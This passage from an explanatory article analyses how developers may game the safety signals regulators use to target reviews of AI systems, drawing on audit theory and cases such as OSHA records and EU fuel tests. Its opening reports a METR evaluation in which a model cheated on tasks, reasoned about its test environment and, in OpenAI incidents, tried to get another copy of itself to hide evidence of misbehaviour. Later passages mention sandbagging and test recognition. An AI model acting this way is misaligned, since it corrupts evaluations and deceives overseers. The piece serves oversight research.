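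METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The Decoder points out that METR's tests were already near their limit, because only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had scored at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol could rank below or above it depending on how METR treated the cheating.

Because the measurement had failed, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and couldn't fully automate AI research. This was a reasonable fallback, but it made the outside assessment depend partly on OpenAI's own figures.

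Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the model to cheat. METR notes that the rate of cheating can depend on how the instructions are worded. METR could calculate all three figures only because it had looked for cheating. A fully automatic test that recorded only passes and failures would have produced the highest figure.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, as such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw the model reasoning about the test environment. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would therefore worry that it had learned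 to avoid detection.

### Which signals are hardest to distort?

Some signals are hard to lower without also lowering the risk. If a bank takes away an AI agent's access to its payment system, the agent both looks and is less risky. Other signals can easily be lowered without reducing the risk, as when a developer makes a system look safer by leaving an awkward result out of a voluntary report. The table compares the main signals, using ratings that are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

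| Signal | What it takes to make a system look safer | Who usually measures it | Whether others can check it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety report | Leaving things out | The developer | Only if it contains enough detail |
| Training compute | A favourable way of counting, or a false figure | The developer | Partly, from records of chips and running time |
| Dangerous-capability test | A weak test, or a model that underperforms | Mostly the developer, sometimes outsiders | Yes, if the same version remains available |
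| General capability score | Underperforming on a test that customers also read | Developers and outsiders | Yes, if the same version remains available |
| Access to tools | Removing the access, or misreporting it | The developer or its customer | Yes, from system logs |
| Incident with an outside victim | Persuading the victim to keep quiet | The victim or the developer | Usually |

Incidents inside a company are much easier to hide than those with an outside victim. Developers are unlikely to understate a general capability score, since a low score hurts sales, but the Llama 4 case shows that little stops them from exaggerating it.

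Outside evaluation helps if the evaluator has enough access and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Many outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, and in the UK exercise, methods limited to this kind of access missed a sandbagging model. Outside evaluators can also lack full independence. METR writes that OpenAI's review of METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change any conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

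Outsiders can also make their tests harder to game. Messing estimates that an evaluation designed to average over sources of error, such as the choice of AI judge, would reduce the room for gaming by about 43%. Keeping the questions secret can also help, but not always. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers and 13 benchmarks, and found that secret questions narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most of the benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, not a prediction.

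Checking a score later requires access to the exact version that produced it. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to one version lets outsiders repeat a test and prevents developers from publishing only their best runs. Arena requires developers to keep a newly listed model available for at least 30 days. That is long enough to repeat a vote but may be too short for a review that takes months.

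## How much gaming does it take to cancel the gain?

Gaming can weaken a signal more than noise can. A very noisy signal ranks systems almost at random, so a regulator using it still finds about 2 problems in 20 reviews, as many as it would by lottery. Gaming can push the result below that, because if developers make faulty systems look safe, the reviewers examine sound ones instead.

### Break-even points in the worked example

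Suppose that developers can hide a share g of the 20 systems with a serious problem, making them look so safe that the signal ranks them last. Nobody hides a sound system, and the hidden systems are otherwise typical of the faulty ones. Then:

finds with gaming ≈ (1 − g) × finds without gaming

Targeting beats the lottery only if it finds more than 2 faulty systems on average. Without gaming, targeting with a signal of r = 0.2 finds 3.4, so the advantage disappears once developers hide about 42% of the faulty systems, or about 8 of the 20.

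| Correlation r | Finds without gaming | Finds if half the faulty systems are hidden | Break-even g, simple formula | Break-even g, counting replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 42% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 54% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 69% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 79% | 83% |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

The simple formula slightly overstates the loss because when a hidden system drops out of the top 20, the next system in the ranking takes its place, and that one may also be faulty. The last column accounts for this. If developers hide all 20 faulty systems, the regulator finds none, however good the signal was.

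The signal also costs money, so much less gaming can make it not worth buying. If collecting it for 200 systems costs as much as one find is worth, the regulator needs 3 finds instead of 2 to break even. With r = 0.3, the simple formula then gives a break-even share of about 31% instead of 54%. The share would also be lower if the hidden systems were the ones that could do the most damage.

The harm from hiding depends heavily on which systems developers hide. Suppose r = 0.2 and developers hide half of all 200 systems, sound and faulty alike. The regulator then chooses 20 systems from a random 100 and still finds 3.1 problems. If developers hide only the 10 faulty systems in that half, the regulator finds fewer than 2.

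Gaming can also reverse the ranking, so that riskier systems tend to look safer. With r = −0.2, the regulator finds about 1 problem. If it knew the ranking was reversed, it could review the 20 systems that look safest and find 3.4. But one bad year wouldn't reveal the reversal, because a regulator choosing systems by lottery would also find one problem or none more than a third of the time.

### When developers can respond to the rule

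Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury chooses a rule for sorting people or products. The Contestant learns the rule, then changes its own data only if the better result is worth the money or effort required. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant by its original data, so it needs a rule that works after the Contestant has responded.

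For example, a regulator announces that it will review every system with a risk score above 60, and every developer can easily lower its system's score by up to 10 points. Systems that would score between 60 and 70 without gaming then avoid review. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 50, only systems with an ungamed score of 60 or less can avoid review, so it reviews the systems it originally wanted to.

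This works because every developer has the same ability to game. If some can take 20 points off their scores and others none, no single line is right for both groups. A line at 50, for example, misses systems from the first group with honest scores up to 70, while flagging systems from the second group that score only 51.

Hardt and colleagues prove that for one broad class of gaming costs, a computer can efficiently learn a rule that is almost as accurate as the best possible one. The problem is much harder outside such classes. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the original work had already shown that the best rule is intractable to compute in general. It proves that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can take impractically long, under a standard assumption in computer science. These are worst-case results, and a regulator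 with 200 systems and one score may have an easier problem. But even the best possible rule can perform poorly if developers differ a lot in their ability to game the score.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in both their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. An observer sees only what they actually do, which depends on both. As the stakes rise, their behavior reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

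A simplified calculation shows what this could do to the 20 reviews:

observed signal = honest signal − s × gaming ability

Here s is how strongly developers game, which rises with the stakes. The honest signal and gaming ability are both measured in standard deviations, and the honest signal has a correlation of 0.5 with risk. The figures come from this formula and the screening model, not from Frankel and Kartik.

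| Strength of gaming, s | Finds if all developers have equal ability | Finds if ability varies but is unrelated to risk | Finds if ability has a correlation of 0.5 with risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

If gaming ability is unrelated to risk, gaming acts like noise and the number of finds never falls below 2. If developers of riskier systems are better at gaming, the ranking reverses once s multiplied by the correlation between ability and risk exceeds the honest signal's correlation with risk, so it takes less gaming to reverse a weak signal than a strong one.

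Nobody seems to have measured how gaming ability relates to risk among AI developers. A very capable model may be both more dangerous and better at recognising tests, which would put the regulator in the last column. But the relationship could also go the other way, as it seems to have in a Brazilian exam. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardised test, either as a low-stakes check on schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, probably because wealthier students prepared more, yet the high-stakes scores predicted how students did at university better than the low-stakes scores did.

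If careful AI developers also worked hardest on their safety scores, gaming could improve the signal in the same way. In the formula, with s = 1, a correlation of −0.5 between gaming ability and risk raises the signal's correlation with risk from 0.5 to 0.63. The comparison with students is limited, though, because preparing for an exam can teach a student something useful, whereas hiding a dangerous capability does not reduce the danger.

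Frankel and Kartik also find that showing a score to more observers can make it less informative for those who already use it. Suppose insurers rely on a safety score and a regulator starts using the same score to choose which systems to review. Developers then have more reason to game it, and the insurers may learn less from it.

In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers show that making a signal harder to game can increase gaming when scores determine prices, such as wages or credit terms. People may come to trust the better score so much more that the benefit of gaming it rises. In their model, this never happens when scores fill a fixed number of places by rank. A regulator with exactly 20 reviews has a fixed number of places to fill, so this is one advantage of ranking over charging developers according to their scores.

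### Ranking or cut-off?

The column for equal ability shows no loss because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. With a fixed cut-off, though, fewer systems are flagged. Suppose r = 0.3 and the cut-off would normally flag 20 systems. If every developer lowers its score by half a standard deviation, the cut-off flags only 7 or 8, and the number of finds falls from 4.3 to 1.9. If the regulator instead reviews the 20 highest-scoring systems, the number of finds stays at 4.3.

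To judge how much harm gaming does, a regulator needs to know how common it is and how unevenly it affects the scores. Two cases outside AI offer evidence on both: American employers who reported their own injury rates, and European carmakers whose cars had to pass a laboratory test.

### Employers near OSHA's cut-offs

An employer just above one of OSHA's cut-offs could have left a few injuries out of its records and dropped off the inspection list. If many had done so, workplaces would have bunched just below the cut-off.

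Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, looked for this pattern in 154,808 pairs of injury records from 61,702 workplaces. Crossing the cut-off for the primary list raised the chance of an inspection by about 23 percentage points, so employers had some reason to stay below it. But the number of workplaces changed smoothly across the cut-off, with no sign of bunching.

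Li and Singleton also checked workplaces that OSHA inspected again within a year of the inspection cycle. Inspectors issued record-keeping citations to only 0.32% of those that had been above the cut-off and 0.35% of those that had been below it. If inspected employers had started hiding injuries to avoid another visit, the first figure should have been higher than the second.

They give two reasons why employers may not have gamed the system. First, OSHA collected the injury rates before it set the cut-offs, so an employer filling in the form couldn't know exactly which number to stay below. For example, employers reported their 2002 injuries in 2003, and OSHA used those figures for inspections from April 2004 to August 2005, with a cut-off of 15 cases per 100 full-time workers in manufacturing. Second, OSHA's inspections include an audit of past injury records, which may discourage false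 reporting.

The stakes were also fairly low. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection raised an employer's average penalty by $6,156. With a 23-percentage-point difference in the chance of inspection, the difference in expected penalties was about $1,400. Employers also had to pay to fix any hazards, but falsifying records may still not have been worth the trouble for many of them.

The evidence can't rule out gaming. Li and Singleton conclude only that employers didn't underreport "at least not locally", meaning near the cut-off. If every employer left out a tenth of its injuries, the whole distribution would shift and still look smooth. The citation rates cover only workplaces that OSHA visited again, and an auditor can miss an injury that nobody wrote down. Employers could also sometimes guess the cut-off, because OSHA kept it at 14 for manufacturers for four consecutive cycles from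 February 2000.

AI developers know much more about the EU's compute threshold than these employers knew about OSHA's cut-offs. The law states the number, and a developer can plan a training run around it. The lack of bunching among American workplaces is therefore weak evidence that developers won't react to the threshold.

### European fuel ratings

European carmakers had more at stake and more notice. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars. No carmaker met it at the time, and if they had all left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. The EU measured emissions in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. The carmakers paid the test facilities, and the rules didn't expressly forbid modifying the test cars.

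According to media and industry accounts, carmakers removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over gaps in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, tried to measure the effect. They calculated each type of car's fuel consumption on the road from 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, mostly in company cars. They then expressed the gap between road and laboratory consumption as a percentage of the laboratory figure.

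| Year the car came out | Average gap | Stage of the EU limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 or earlier | 12% | No binding limit |
| 2007 | 19% | Announcement |
| 2009 | 30% | Final law |
| 2012 | 47% | First year of enforcement |
| 2014 | 54% | Limit still tightening |

Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in laboratory ratings after the policy began was false. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined records on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries and also found a growing gap between laboratory ratings and real-world fuel use. It rose from 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017, levelling off after 2015. Among German drivers who logged their fuel on the website Spritmonitor, the gap rose from 7% in 2001 to 24% in 2011 and 37% in 2017.

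Gaming doesn't explain all of the gap. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, finds that driving behaviour, traffic and the way a car is equipped all have a strong influence. The test may also have been unrealistic from the start, which would explain a gap before 2007. But these causes could explain the later rise only if they had changed sharply just as the limit came in. Reynaert and Sallee found much the same rise after allowing for the type of car, when people drove it and how far. They call their evidence of gaming suggestive and can't think of a plausible alternative explanation.

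For a regulator that ranks systems, their most useful finding is that the gap rose for every major carmaker but did not come to vary more between types of car. They suggest this happened because the limit applied to a carmaker's average, so carmakers benefited from gaming every model, and because engineers who had learned how to prepare one test car could use the same tricks on the rest at little extra cost. Buyers could therefore still get a fair idea of which of two 2014 cars used less fuel, but they would have been badly misled when comparing a 2014 car with a 2006 one, as was a regulator with a fixed limit.

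Tietge and colleagues report that the spread did widen among the Spritmonitor drivers, but this doesn't show that the ranking got worse. Part of the widening may be arithmetic. If carmakers cut every official figure by the same proportion, and this alone raised the average gap from 7% to 37%, the spread of the percentage gaps would widen by 28% without changing the cars' ranking. The Spritmonitor figures also reflect differences between individual drivers, whereas Reynaert and Sallee averaged across the drivers of each type of car.

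The EU began introducing a more realistic test in 2017. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that for German cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. The gap then began to grow again. Data from fuel meters built into cars across the EU show a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The Spritmonitor figures for those years are lower, 11% to 12%, probably partly because they cover mostly private cars.

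The new gaps vary enough to change how some cars rank. Among petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, the average gap for 2021 to 2023 was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault. At those averages, a Renault with an official figure 10% below a Toyota's would emit about 4% more on the road.

Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, are a much more extreme case. Their road emissions were 265% above the official figure for cars registered in 2021 and 401% above it for those registered in 2023. With the average gaps for 2023, a plug-in hybrid with an official figure of 30 grams per kilometre would emit about 150 grams on the road, and a petrol car with an official figure of 120 would emit about 143. The hybrid would be slightly dirtier than the petrol car, even though its official figure is only a quarter as high.

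Díaz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the official formula, which assumes that people drive plug-in hybrids on electricity much more than they do. This is the regulator's error rather than cheating in the laboratory, but it distorts the ranking just as gaming by a few developers would, and it rewards carmakers for selling the cars it overrates most. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by giving a system credit for a safeguard that customers usually switch off.

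The EU could discover the error because fuel use on the road is easy to measure. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that the EU adjusted the formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, though a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. AI regulators have no similarly easy way to measure a system's actual risk, so they would need intensive reviews to find out whether developers have shifted all scores in the same way or hidden the most dangerous systems.

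## How should reviews be assigned when signals can be gamed?

A regulator can make gaming less rewarding even if it can't tell how much is going on. It can rely on signals that are harder to fake or stop developers from choosing who measures them, and field experiments support both approaches. It can also assign some reviews at random, check the signals themselves, or keep some of its plans secret, but the case for these rests mostly on mathematics and simulation.

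### Assigning some reviews by lot

The simplest precaution is to assign a share of the reviews at random, regardless of the signal. The table applies this random share to the worked example of 200 systems, 20 problems and 20 reviews, using a signal with a correlation of 0.5.

| Reviews assigned by lot | Finds if nobody games | Finds if all 20 faulty systems are hidden | Chance of review for the system that looks safest |
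|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10% |

If the regulator assigns 5 of the 20 reviews by lottery, it makes 0.8 fewer finds in a year without gaming than if it had targeted all 20, and about 0.5 more in the worst year. That is a poor trade if finds are all that matter. Under the simple formula for gaming, the mixture beats both pure targeting and a pure lottery only when developers hide roughly 60% to 70% of the faulty systems.

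One better reason to assign a share of reviews at random is that it gives the regulator results for systems that the signal rates as safe, which its records would otherwise lack. But these results build up slowly. Even without gaming, five random reviews a year find no problems in about two years out of three.

Another reason is deterrence, since no developer can be sure of escaping review. But at a 2.7% chance of review, the loss from being found out would have to be about 37 times the gain from cutting corners to deter a developer that cares only about money.

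A random share also limits what developers can learn by experimenting. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) studies a system that American airports began using in 1999 to pick passengers for closer searches. It argues that a terrorist group could send its members on harmless trips, see which of them the system never picked, and use them for the attack. Searches based on the profile would then be wasted, and the group would face only the random ones. The paper concludes that the system was less secure than choosing passengers entirely at random.

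An AI developer could do something similar by submitting several versions of a product and then widely releasing one that wasn't reviewed. The regulator can't hide which versions it reviewed, because a developer always notices an intensive review. If the regulator assigns 15 reviews by a signal and 5 by lot, a developer that has learned how to look safe faces a 2.7% chance of review, compared with 10% if all 20 are assigned by lot. A developer also can't learn how to avoid a lottery, because escaping one draw doesn't affect its chances in the next.

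### The square-root rule

A regulator can choose a middle course between a lottery and a strict ranking, giving every system some chance of review but favouring the riskier ones. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) calculates that airport screeners should check people in proportion to the square root of their risk. In an example from Scientific American's *Math against Profiling*, someone nine times as likely to be a terrorist would face three times as many checks.

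The reasoning is short. Suppose there is one offender, person i is the offender with probability pᵢ, and a share qᵢ of all checks goes to that person. If person i is the offender, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, so:

expected number of checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pₙ/qₙ

If everyone gets the same share of checks, the expected number of checks needed to find the target is n, the number of people. It is also n if shares are proportional to risk, because each person's risk divided by their share is then 1, and these ratios add up to n. Profiling in proportion to risk is therefore no better than checking everyone equally. The abstract quoted in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010) explains that screeners waste time checking the same innocent people again and again. The expected number of checks is smallest when each person's share is proportional to the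 square root of their risk.

The next table applies this to 200 AI systems, exactly one of which has a dangerous fault. Each of 20 systems looks nine times as likely to have it as each of the other 180. The last two rows drop Press's assumption that screeners may check the same person repeatedly.

| How the regulator chooses | Average reviews needed to find the fault |
|---|---|
| By lot, with repeats | 200 |
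| In proportion to risk, with repeats | 200 |
| By the square root of risk, with repeats | 160 |
| By lot, never repeating a review | about 100 |
| Riskiest first, never repeating a review | about 60 |

A regulator that keeps a list of the systems it has reviewed should therefore ignore the square-root rule and work down the ranking. Press's model assumes that airport screeners have no such list. The rule becomes more relevant to AI if developers change their systems so often that a clean review is soon out of date.

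Press also assumes that the screeners know everyone's true risk, so his result doesn't cover gaming. But his square-root rule does less badly than proportional checks when a signal is wrong. If a developer has made the one faulty system look like the 180 safer ones, finding it takes an average of 360 reviews under proportional checks, 240 under the square-root rule and 200 under random selection.

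### Checking the signal itself

When a system looks safe, a regulator can check whether its signals have been gamed instead of reviewing it in depth. For example, it could rerun a reported test on the same version of the model, or compare a reported compute figure with records of which chips were used and how long they ran. Either check should take far fewer resources than an intensive review.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to the theory of strategic classification. In most earlier models, the decision-maker could defend against gaming only by improving the scoring rule, so it had to ignore or give less weight to informative signals that people could easily fake. With checks, it can keep using those signals.

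In the paper's example, a loan applicant falls one point short of approval. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant and being caught faking is worth −1, so getting caught means losing 2 compared with approval. The applicant can earn a credential honestly, inflate their reported income or inflate their reported assets. The expected loss from faking is the effort it takes plus twice the chance of being caught.

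| Way to gain the missing point | Effort | Total cost with 5% detection | Total cost with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Inflate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With 5% detection, the applicant inflates their assets. With 40%, they earn the credential. In general, faking stops when:

chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ saving from faking

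Inflating assets saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential, so 20% detection is enough to deter it. For income, 15% is enough. But the lender has to check both. If it checks assets at 40% and income at only 5%, the applicant inflates their income instead, at a total cost of 0.4. Similarly, a regulator that verifies training compute but accepts any safety report could shift the gaming from compute to safety reports.

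Checks look like good value in the worked example. Suppose each one costs $20,000 and always exposes a faked signal. For the price of two $300,000 reviews, the regulator can check 30 systems, or 15% of the total. With a correlation of 0.5, the remaining 18 reviews find 6.0 problems, compared with 6.5 for all 20. The checks more than make up for that loss if they stop developers from hiding two of the 20 faulty systems. For the checks to deter faking, a developer who is caught would have to lose about seven times what it saved by faking.

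Checks sometimes wrongly accuse honest developers, so once the detection rate is high enough to stop faking, more checking only adds wrongful accusations. Suppose 20% detection is enough, and an honest developer's chance of being wrongly accused is a tenth of the detection rate. Doubling detection to 40% would raise the share of honest developers wrongly accused from 2% to 4% without deterring anyone else. If accusations became common enough, honest developers would stop taking part. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, under certain conditions, accuracy is highest at exactly the level of checking that stops the faking.

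The regulator could also check less and punish more, since developers respond only to the amount of checking multiplied by the penalty. This is cheaper but harsher on anyone wrongly accused. In the model, a private company that doesn't bear this harm sets the highest penalty it can and checks as little as possible, while a planner who cares about everyone checks more and punishes less.

Some faking may also be worth tolerating, because a single rate of checking deters those with the most to lose, and catching the rest may not be worth the extra checking. A large company with a reputation to protect would probably stop faking sooner than a start-up with few assets. These results are all theoretical, and the paper tests them only on simulated populations.

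### Making every false claim equally unattractive

If developers can choose among several false claims, the regulator needs to decide how often to check each one. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this for benefit claims, loans and taxes. People report which category they belong to, some categories pay more than others, and anyone caught lying pays a penalty. The best policies they find are built around this formula:

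chance of checking a claim = (payment for the claim − u) / penalty for a false claim

Here u is the amount a liar can expect to keep. It is the same for every claim the formula covers, so no lie is more tempting than another. Anyone whose payment for telling the truth is above u has no reason to lie.

In the simplest case, honest members of a low category receive 1 and members of a high category receive 2, while a low-category member who falsely claims the high payment faces a penalty of 4 if caught. The critical rate is (2 − 1) / 4, or 25%. Everyone in the low category lies if the agency checks a smaller share of claims than that, and tells the truth if it checks even slightly more. At exactly 25% they are indifferent between the two, so the agency should aim just above it.

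Suppose AI developers rate their own systems as high, medium or low risk. A medium rating saves the developer $1 million in compliance costs compared with a high one, and a low rating saves $3 million. A false rating costs the developer $10 million if the regulator discovers it. To make lying unprofitable, the regulator should check slightly more than 10% of medium ratings and slightly more than 30% of low ones. If it checked only low ratings, developers of risky systems would rate them medium instead.

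If 100 of the 200 systems are truly low-risk and 60 are medium, this takes about 36 checks. Doubling the penalty to $20 million would halve that to 18. Das and colleagues prove that, in general, higher penalties let an agency check proportionally fewer claims without changing anyone's behaviour.

If a regulator can make too few checks, developers with risky systems may all keep claiming to be low-risk. Suppose all 200 developers make that claim and the regulator can check only 20, so each claim has a 10% chance of being checked. A false claim then saves $3 million but carries an expected penalty of only $1 million, so no developer with a risky system has a reason to be honest while the others lie. In this example, the regulator can't rule out that outcome with 40 or fewer checks, however it assigns them.

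The formula sends the most checks to the systems reported as safest. This is compatible with targeting, because those checks discourage false claims, while intensive reviews find the faults. A regulator can therefore check the paperwork of systems that look safe and save its intensive reviews mostly for systems that look dangerous.

### Relying less on signals that are easy to fake

A regulator can also change the score itself. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) presents a scoring rule that gives less weight to behaviour people can easily change, and tests it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Lenders there often base loan decisions on how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned to game those decisions.

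The researchers installed an app that recorded phone use. In some weeks it paid people to change one kind of behaviour, for example 3 shillings for every text they sent. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each kind of behaviour was to manipulate. Texts were easier than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. People also differed in gaming ability, and someone near the top of the range found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone near the bottom.

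In other weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income, or some other characteristic. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The ordinary rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule lowered the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents, but cut the weight on texts to 0.107 cents.

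The researchers randomly varied which rule people faced and whether they could see it. The table shows the typical error in dollars, combining the results for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, but the rule is secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, and people can see the rule | 4.93 | 4.31 |

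The robust rule did slightly worse than the ordinary rule when nobody had a reason to game, but its error was 13% lower when the rules were published. Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Moving from a secret ordinary rule to a published robust one would have raised an organisation's error by only 8%.

The experiment shows that real people game a published score and that a rule can allow for it, but the exact percentages are uncertain because each result for a published rule comes from fewer than 260 weekly observations. The predictions of income were also weak to begin with, and a simple rule using three kinds of behaviour explained less than 2% of the variation in income.

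An AI regulator couldn't pay hundreds of developers to practise gaming its signals, but it could ask former developers and evaluators which signals are easiest to fake. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how phone users would respond. The costs implied by their guesses were too low overall, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

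A less accurate signal can be the better choice if it is harder to fake. In the worked example, reviews assigned by a signal with a correlation of 0.5 find 6.5 problems without gaming, and reviews assigned by one with a correlation of 0.3 find 4.3. If nobody can fake the weaker signal, using it finds more problems once developers game the stronger one to hide more than about a third of the faulty systems.

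### Secret schedules and minimum evidence

The remedies so far concern a single decision, but regulators often receive reports from the same company year after year. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that files 12 reports, one every six months, and an auditor who usually checks four of them. The company can overstate its results by 5 percentage points.

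If the company knows which four of its twelve reports the auditor will check, it makes those four honest and inflates the other eight, and the auditor never notices. Drawing the schedule at random doesn't help if the company sees the draw. If the auditor keeps the draw private, a company that guesses has a 1 in 495 chance of picking all four correctly. In all 30 simulated runs with a private schedule, the auditor caught the company, whether it guessed or inflated every report.

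The company can also hide behind a small sample. The auditor allows for chance differences by accepting any gap smaller than:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the reported rate and n is the number of cases behind it. If p is 50%, the auditor tolerates a gap of 3.1 points for a report based on 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for one based on 100. A company that cuts its sample to 100 can therefore overstate its results by 5 points in every report without being caught. To counter this, the auditor can set an evidence floor and flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases. This catches the company at the first check, but it would also flag an honest company that had only a few cases to report.

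A third policy, escalation, checks reports occasionally until one looks wrong, then checks every report after that. Against a company that always overstates its results, this cuts the number of unchecked reports from eight to four by doubling the number of checks. It fails completely if the company knows the basic schedule and behaves well on those dates.

| What the company does | Result with regular, announced checks | Remedy | Result with the remedy |
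|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly only when it expects a check | Never caught | Private random schedule | Caught in every run |
| Bases its reports on too few cases | Never caught | Minimum sample of 500 | Caught at the first check |
| Always overstates its results | Caught, but eight reports go unchecked | Escalation | Caught later, but only four reports go unchecked |

Burnat and Davidson chose the simulation's numbers to trigger each kind of gaming, not to match real companies. The simulated company has no profits or penalties, and it doesn't change its plan after being caught. The simulation shows how each remedy could work but doesn't estimate how much gaming it would prevent.

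An evidence floor would suit tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer can make a model look safe by asking it few questions or making little effort to draw out its abilities, so a regulator could require a minimum number of attempts, better tools or some training on correct examples before accepting a low score. A private schedule would help less, because a model that recognises tests can behave well in them without knowing the schedule.

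### Changing who does the measuring

A conflict of interest can make a signal unreliable even if an outsider produces it. In Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission pollution audits from private auditors they chose and paid, so an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment published in 2013. They randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later received extra pay for accuracy. Auditors under the old arrangement had systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. They reported more truthfully under the new one, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

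This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because it involved real companies and a real regulator, and the researchers measured the harm itself as well as the reports. They introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell which mattered most.

Outside evaluators of AI depend on developers, much as auditors in Gujarat once depended on the plants they audited. A regulator could collect a fee from developers, assign evaluators itself and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified evaluators. With so few groups, random assignment offers little variety, and a group that upsets one large developer may still need its cooperation next year.

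### What should stay secret?

Keeping a signal secret makes it harder to game, but it also prevents developers from planning for the rule or challenging mistakes, and outsiders from checking the formula for bias. Chicago's restaurant model partly ranked businesses by how strict their last inspector had been, and researchers discovered this because the city had published its data and code.

The regulator can announce the kinds of evidence it uses, how often it checks each kind and what happens to those who fake it, while keeping the test questions and the results of each draw private. Burnat and Davidson's private schedule works this way, since the company knows the policy but not the dates. Hiding the rate of checking may backfire because, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out, developers who underestimate the rate will fake more than they would if they knew it.

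Instead of keeping a cut-off secret, a regulator can also set it after collecting the data, as OSHA did with injury reports. An AI regulator that ranks systems after all the scores are in gets the same protection against gaming. But when a threshold triggers legal duties, as in the EU, developers need to know it before they spend money on a training run. Secrecy is easier to defend when the only consequence is a review.

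Well-timed warnings can also help. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies hospital staff who look at patients' records without a good reason. When someone opens a record in suspicious circumstances, the system can warn them that an auditor may investigate, which gives them a chance to stop. In simulations with more than 10 million real record requests, the auditor did better by issuing these warnings selectively than by issuing none. However, warnings may also deter staff who have a good reason to look. An AI regulator could similarly tell a developer with an oddly low score that it may repeat the test, and let the developer correct the score first.

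### A few large developers and weak penalties

Most of the theory is about many small players and a regulator that can punish them. Frontier AI has a few large developers that often give access voluntarily, so some remedies would be weaker there and others stronger.

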